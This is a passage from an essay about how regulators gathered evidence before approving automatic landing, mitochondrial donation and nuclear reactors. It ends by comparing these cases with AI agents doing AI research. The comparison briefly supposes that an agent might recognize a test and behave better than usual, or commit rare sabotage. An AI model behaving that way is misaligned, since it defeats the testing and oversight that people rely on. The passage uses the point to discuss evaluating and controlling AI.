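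Manufacturers today simulate landings and use test flights to check the simulation. If they can't find strong enough winds for the tests, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* lets them ask the regulator to accept as few as four landings at 80% or more of the intended wind limit, provided the system has proved robust. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) adds that test flights may not establish reliability without in-service data or further analysis.

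### Permission in stages

Britain's Air Registration Board, which decided whether aircraft were fit to fly, issued a working document on automatic landing in 1961. It approved the Trident's system on June 3, 1965, and a week later 80 passengers became the first in the world to experience an "Autoflare" landing on a scheduled flight, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). The flight was from Paris to London (Airways Magazine's *worlds first automatic landing*).

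Autoflare automated only part of the landing, because the autopilot controlled the plane's descent while the pilot steered. This version also had two channels, not three. If two channels disagree, nobody knows which is right, so the pilot has to take over. That is acceptable when the pilot can see the runway but not in thick fog.

The board widened its permission over the next ten years, as it gained evidence from the stage before.

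| Year | What the Trident could do |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Automatic flare with passengers on board |
| 1968 | Category II landings, where the pilot must see the runway by about 100 feet |
| 1972 | Category IIIA landings, in thicker fog |
| 1975 | Category IIIB landings, in thicker fog still |

As in the Utah acne pilot, oversight loosened in steps, but the board didn't fix all the rules at the start. In the late 1960s, Mayes explained in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts, because the board didn't want to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. Mayes worked for Smiths Industries, which made the equipment, and may have liked the flexibility. This approach let the rules improve with the evidence, but a regulator that writes rules while a company waits for approval could also come under pressure to make them lenient.

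The tests changed the views of at least one powerful group, American officials, who had wanted to give pilots better aids and keep them in control. In 1961 the US Federal Aviation Agency sent a plane to Britain to try the automatic system, tested it further at home, and from then on strongly supported full automation. Easson's account comes from the British side, but the international adoption of automatic landing is consistent with it.

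The evidence was also ready in time, since the board approved landings in fog only after seeing it. It took 15 years to get from the first demonstration to the first passengers, and 25 to reach the last stage in the table. Caution explains only part of the delay. The unit gave automatic landing a low priority until the Royal Air Force asked for it in 1954, and in 1956 it lost access to the only airfield with suitable cables. Landing without cables also had to wait for better radio beams.

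Meanwhile, airlines kept diverting and canceling flights in fog. That must have cost a good deal, but perhaps less than one would think, given that operators of another British airliner, the VC10, curtailed automatic landing for economic reasons in 1974, after 3,500 landings. Testing was also dangerous. In 1956, an engine failure killed a pilot, Les Coe, and the scientist in charge of the project, Joe Birkle, although the landing system wasn't to blame.

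### DNA from three people

Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy. They have their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in it can cause incurable disease in many organs. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with an egg from a donor whose mitochondria are healthy. *Mitochondrial Replacement* describes two ways to do it. Doctors can move the mother's chromosomes into the donor's egg before fertilization, or they can fertilize both eggs and then move the parents' DNA. The second method, pronuclear transfer, destroys an embryo each time.

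*Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* explains that researchers first moved nuclei between mouse embryos in the early 1980s, before anyone had linked mitochondrial mutations to disease. The idea of using this technique for mitochondrial donation came much later.

Parliament had to decide whether to allow the treatment. The decision depended partly on facts, such as how often faulty mitochondria would reach the child. It also depended on values, including whether people may make a genetic change that daughters could pass on, and whether having a genetically related child justifies the risk. Several bodies considered these questions separately.

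| Who | When | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| An expert panel for the fertility regulator | 2011, 2013 and 2014 | Is it safe, and does it work? |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics | 2012 | Is it ethical? |
| The regulator's public consultation | 2012–2013 | What does the public think? |
| The government's consultation | 2014 | Are the draft rules right? |
| Parliament | February 2015 | Should it be legal? |

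Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, trace the process to a 1998 report that recommended allowing research on embryos for this purpose. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, gave their team at Newcastle University a research license in 2005, after 16 months of review. In 2008 Parliament gave itself the power to allow treatment later. Until it used that power, researchers could create the embryos but not use them to start a pregnancy. This boundary was useful because scientists could collect evidence without creating a child who would have to live with any mistake.

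The House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The rules took effect in October 2015 and made Britain the first country to license the treatment. The regulator still had to approve each patient's case, and it licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017.

### Whether the deliberation made a difference

Critics accused the government of rushing the law. Craven and colleagues reject this, pointing to 17 years of debate. They aren't neutral, since they spent much of that time working toward the treatment, but the sequence of reviews and votes is public record. An official evaluation praised the regulator's consultation as exemplary.

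A long process can still leave people out. *Rendered invisible?* reviews the main British documents and criticizes the debates for paying so little attention to the women who provide the eggs. These women go through a medical procedure for someone else's benefit, much as outsiders may bear the risk of a company's decision about AI. Another round of consultation wouldn't have fixed this unless somebody had thought to ask about them.

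The scientific reviews also left more uncertainty than their wording suggests. All three found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but they could draw only on experiments on animals, human eggs and early human embryos. Nobody had followed a treated child for even a year. Parliament therefore accepted a risk that further expert review could not have removed.

Members of Parliament might have voted the same way without the deliberation. By 2008 Parliament had already decided that it might allow the treatment, and the ethics inquiry, the consultation and the safety panel were all broadly in favor. But the reviews could have stopped the treatment if they had found something alarming, and they probably made a controversial law easier to accept. They seem to have reassured people more than they changed minds, which was still useful if the reassurance was justified.

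The first substantial results came ten years after the vote. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, published in 2025, describes 22 women who had pronuclear transfer. Eight became pregnant, and the treatment had led to eight live births and one continuing pregnancy. Faulty DNA made up between 0% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood.

This is encouraging, because such faults usually cause illness only at much higher levels. But 16% is far above the average of less than 2% found in earlier laboratory work, according to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*. Even a small amount of carried-over DNA matters because its share can grow as an embryo develops. The sample is also very small. Even if all eight babies stay healthy, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

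The same clinical program offered 39 other women ordinary embryo testing, which led to 18 births. Their pregnancy rate was 41%, similar to the 36% for pronuclear transfer. These rates don't allow a fair comparison of the two methods, because the program offered pronuclear transfer to the women with the most faulty DNA, for whom embryo testing was less likely to work.

We can also use these figures to guess roughly how many people the delay affected. In November 2010, researchers and supporters asked the government to use its power, and the rules took effect five years later. If women had come forward at the same rate as after the 2017 license, five more years would have meant about 14 more patients and five more babies. That matters a great deal to those families, some of whom may have had a sick child or no child instead.

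But some of that time was unavoidable. In 2013, experiments on human eggs still showed that one of the methods needed improvement, so starting earlier might have led to worse results. Other countries have waited much longer. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* reports that the only country besides Britain to have legally approved the treatment is Australia, in 2022, and notes that ethical and safety concerns remain.

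### Reactors before risk estimates

Nuclear power developed in the opposite order. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. In 1957 it published an estimate of the harm that the worst accident could do, but it had no good way to estimate the probability. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that anyone could calculate it.

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. General Electric began in 1953 but found that its statisticians didn't understand reactors and its engineers didn't understand statistics. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The Atomic Energy Commission recognized that this was far too optimistic to be useful.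 It also decided not to publish its new estimates of the damage, which were worse than those of 1957.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished work. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 its adviser Stephen Hanauer recruited the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this as a gamble that almost ended in a fiasco, and quotes Hanauer as wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

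The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which took about 70 person-years of work and cost $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors its team expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team estimated that most core melts would do little harm to the public, and put the chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many.

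The study came too late to inform the decision to build the first plants, but its team hoped it would help people decide how much to rely on nuclear power in the future. They did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, which they thought a broader part of society should decide.

### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what might happen next, while a fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, illustrate fault-tree logic with two open valves on parallel pipes. Both valves have to fail shut before the flow stops, so an "and" gate joins the two failures. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the failure.

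Suppose a small leak starts in a reactor's cooling system once in 100 years of operation. Two emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and one is enough. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they both lose power. The fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails:

(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

Loss of power accounts for most of this, even though each pump is ten times more likely to fail by itself. Adding a third pump on the same power supply would therefore help very little. This kind of finding can be useful even if the exact numbers are wrong.

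The event tree then combines the leak, the cooling and the containment building, which is meant to hold in any radioactive material. Suppose the building fails in one core melt out of ten.

| Emergency cooling | Containment building | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No core melt | About 1 in 100 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melt, little release | About 1 in 101,000 |
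| Fails | Fails | Core melt and large release | About 1 in 910,000 |

Now suppose the operators misread a gauge and switch off the working pumps in 1 leak out of 100. The chance that cooling fails rises from 0.0011 to about 0.011, so a core melt becomes ten times as likely. If nobody thinks of this mistake, the calculation omits it and looks just as precise. An AI company has the same problem when it lists the ways an agent might cause harm.

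### The 1978 review

The study soon drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 a member of Congress complained that it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC, which had taken over regulating nuclear power, asked seven experts, Lewis and colleagues, to review it. The group included former critics and former defenders of the study.

The reviewers concluded that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more, but they couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The data were often inadequate, some statistical methods were wrong, and the calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had found.

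Experience couldn't settle the matter because American operators had run their largest reactors for only about 300 reactor-years in total, without a core melt. By the 3/n rule, this shows that the chance of a melt is probably below 1 in 100 per reactor-year, a limit far above 1 in 20,000. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the risk was far below that limit.

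The reviewers directed some of their strongest criticism at the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and members of the public read. The summary didn't properly describe either the possible harm or the uncertainty. In 1974 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Dixy Lee Ray, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. That comparison hid how much the reactor estimate depended on uncertain judgments, because poker odds can be calculated exactly.

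The review also found that, in its research and rules, the NRC was neglecting the study's most useful results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances contributed a lot to the risk, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It still accepted that the study offered important insights, but newspapers reported that the agency had called the study unreliable. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) quotes Tom Murley, who later ran the agency's office for reactor regulation, as recalling that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

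### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a pump failure, and then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

The study had found that a small leak could lead to a core melt and that operators' mistakes were an important part of the risk. It had also correctly predicted that the containment building would hold in most of the radioactive material. But it had examined a reactor of a different design, and it hadn't identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators turned off the pumps because of a misleading reading. So the study had identified a neglected type of accident but hadn't predicted this one.

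The accident is also some evidence that the study's estimate was too low. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt within about 300 reactor-years is 1.5%. Even if the true rate were five times higher, which was the margin of error the study allowed for, the chance would be only about 7%. One accident can't prove much, and Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, later judged the study's frequencies to be "more or less right". The NRC's next major study, in 1990, found plants safer than the 1975 study had. But it used 15 more years of data, and plants had changed after the accident, so it doesn't show whether the old estimate was right for the old plants.

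After Three Mile Island, official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment. The NRC funded research on earthquakes, fires and human error to fill the gaps in the original study. Adoption was still slow. In 1975 the study had identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC didn't make a rule about it until 1988. It formally endorsed wider use of risk assessment in 1995, and in 1998 and 2004 it published guides on using it in decisions about particular plants. Risk assessment supplemented the older safety rules.

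The study did change some things quickly. The main source of core-melt risk it found in one type of reactor was a valve problem, which operators had dealt with in the reactors concerned by 1978. A specific fault with an obvious repair was much easier to act on than a general finding that regulators had the wrong priorities. The NRC, like the intelligence agencies that ignored their own forecasting market, had useful information that didn't fit how it worked, and it took an accident to change that.

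Nobody knows whether earlier action on small leaks would have prevented the accident. Better training and a clearer control panel might have prevented it, and more than three years earlier the study had given reasons to work on both. If so, the consequences of ignoring the tool included a ruined reactor and lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power.

### Comparing the cases with AI

Automatic landing and mitochondrial donation had several advantages that decisions about AI often lack.

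| | Automatic landing | Mitochondrial donation | Reactors | An AI agent doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse? | The Air Registration Board | Parliament and the regulator | The NRC, but dozens of plants were already running | Usually only the company itself |
| How fast did the technology change? | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | New models arrive within months |
| What could people count? | Where and how hard each plane landed | Births and levels of faulty DNA | Failures of parts, but hardly any core melts | Mistakes on ordinary tasks, but not rare sabotage |

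A regulator that can refuse approval gives companies a reason to produce evidence. Smiths Industries and the Trident's makers had to satisfy the Air Registration Board before automatic landing could be used on passenger flights. So u in the earlier model was high from the start, and nobody had to persuade the airline to look at the results. An AI company's board can ignore a bad result unless a law or its own rules prevent it.

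Automatic landing technology changed slowly, so evidence about it stayed useful. According to Easson, the landing systems of recent years work in basically the same way as the one the unit demonstrated in 1950, so engineers in 1965 could still learn from test flights made in 1958. An AI company replaces its models much sooner than that. It could reuse its tests, but it would have to run them again on each new model.

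Automatic landing is also easier to test than an AI agent. An autopilot can't recognize a test flight and behave better than usual, as an agent might, so engineers could safely extrapolate from recorded landings. Their methods transfer best to the ordinary systems around an agent, such as the software that limits its spending.

Waiting was also safer in the British cases. If regulators delayed automatic landing by a year, passengers were diverted to other airports for longer, but no rival airline could gain a decisive advantage. Parliament could take three rounds of scientific advice without worrying that another country would do something irreversible with mitochondrial donation. An AI company that waits may fall behind a less careful one, so a 17-year process is an unrealistic model for AI.

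The reactor case is probably closer to AI in this respect. Officials had a strong interest in reassuring the public, companies had already invested a great deal, and the worst outcome was too rare for anyone to estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. The case also suggests that a tool can be useful even if it arrives late. Rasmussen's team couldn't affect the decision to build the first 50 plants, but they found faults that operators could fix. Epistemic tools that arrive after AI has taken over much of AI research could be useful in the same way, as long as people can still change or shut down the AI systems.

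### What three cases can't establish

Three hand-picked cases can't show that early tools generally lead to better decisions. If the two British cases count as early and successful, and the American one as late and unsuccessful, timing matches outcome perfectly. But even if timing and outcome were unrelated, they would match this well one time in three.

Even that count is generous. The treated babies are still very young, so it is too soon to call mitochondrial donation a success. Opinion of the reactor study has also changed more than once. Its critics seemed right in January 1979, but that had reversed by April. The American Nuclear Society's article warns that the happy ending has made histories of risk assessment read as if success had been inevitable. If the relief valve at Three Mile Island had closed properly, many people might remember the study mainly as an embarrassment.

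The cases also differ in many ways besides timing. A bad landing can kill everyone on board within seconds, while faulty mitochondria may take years to make a child ill. Britain and the United States had different regulators, and reactors had far more political opponents than autopilots did. Any of these differences could partly explain why the cases turned out differently.

A better test would start with a list of every technology that a few national regulators considered over, say, 50 years. Researchers who didn't know how each technology turned out would record when good tests or forecasts became available, and other researchers would separately judge the decisions. The list would have to include technologies that regulators refused or that companies gave up on. These are easy to overlook, because nobody celebrates a refusal for preventing a disaster, and the people whom a wrongly refused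 technology would have helped may never find out.
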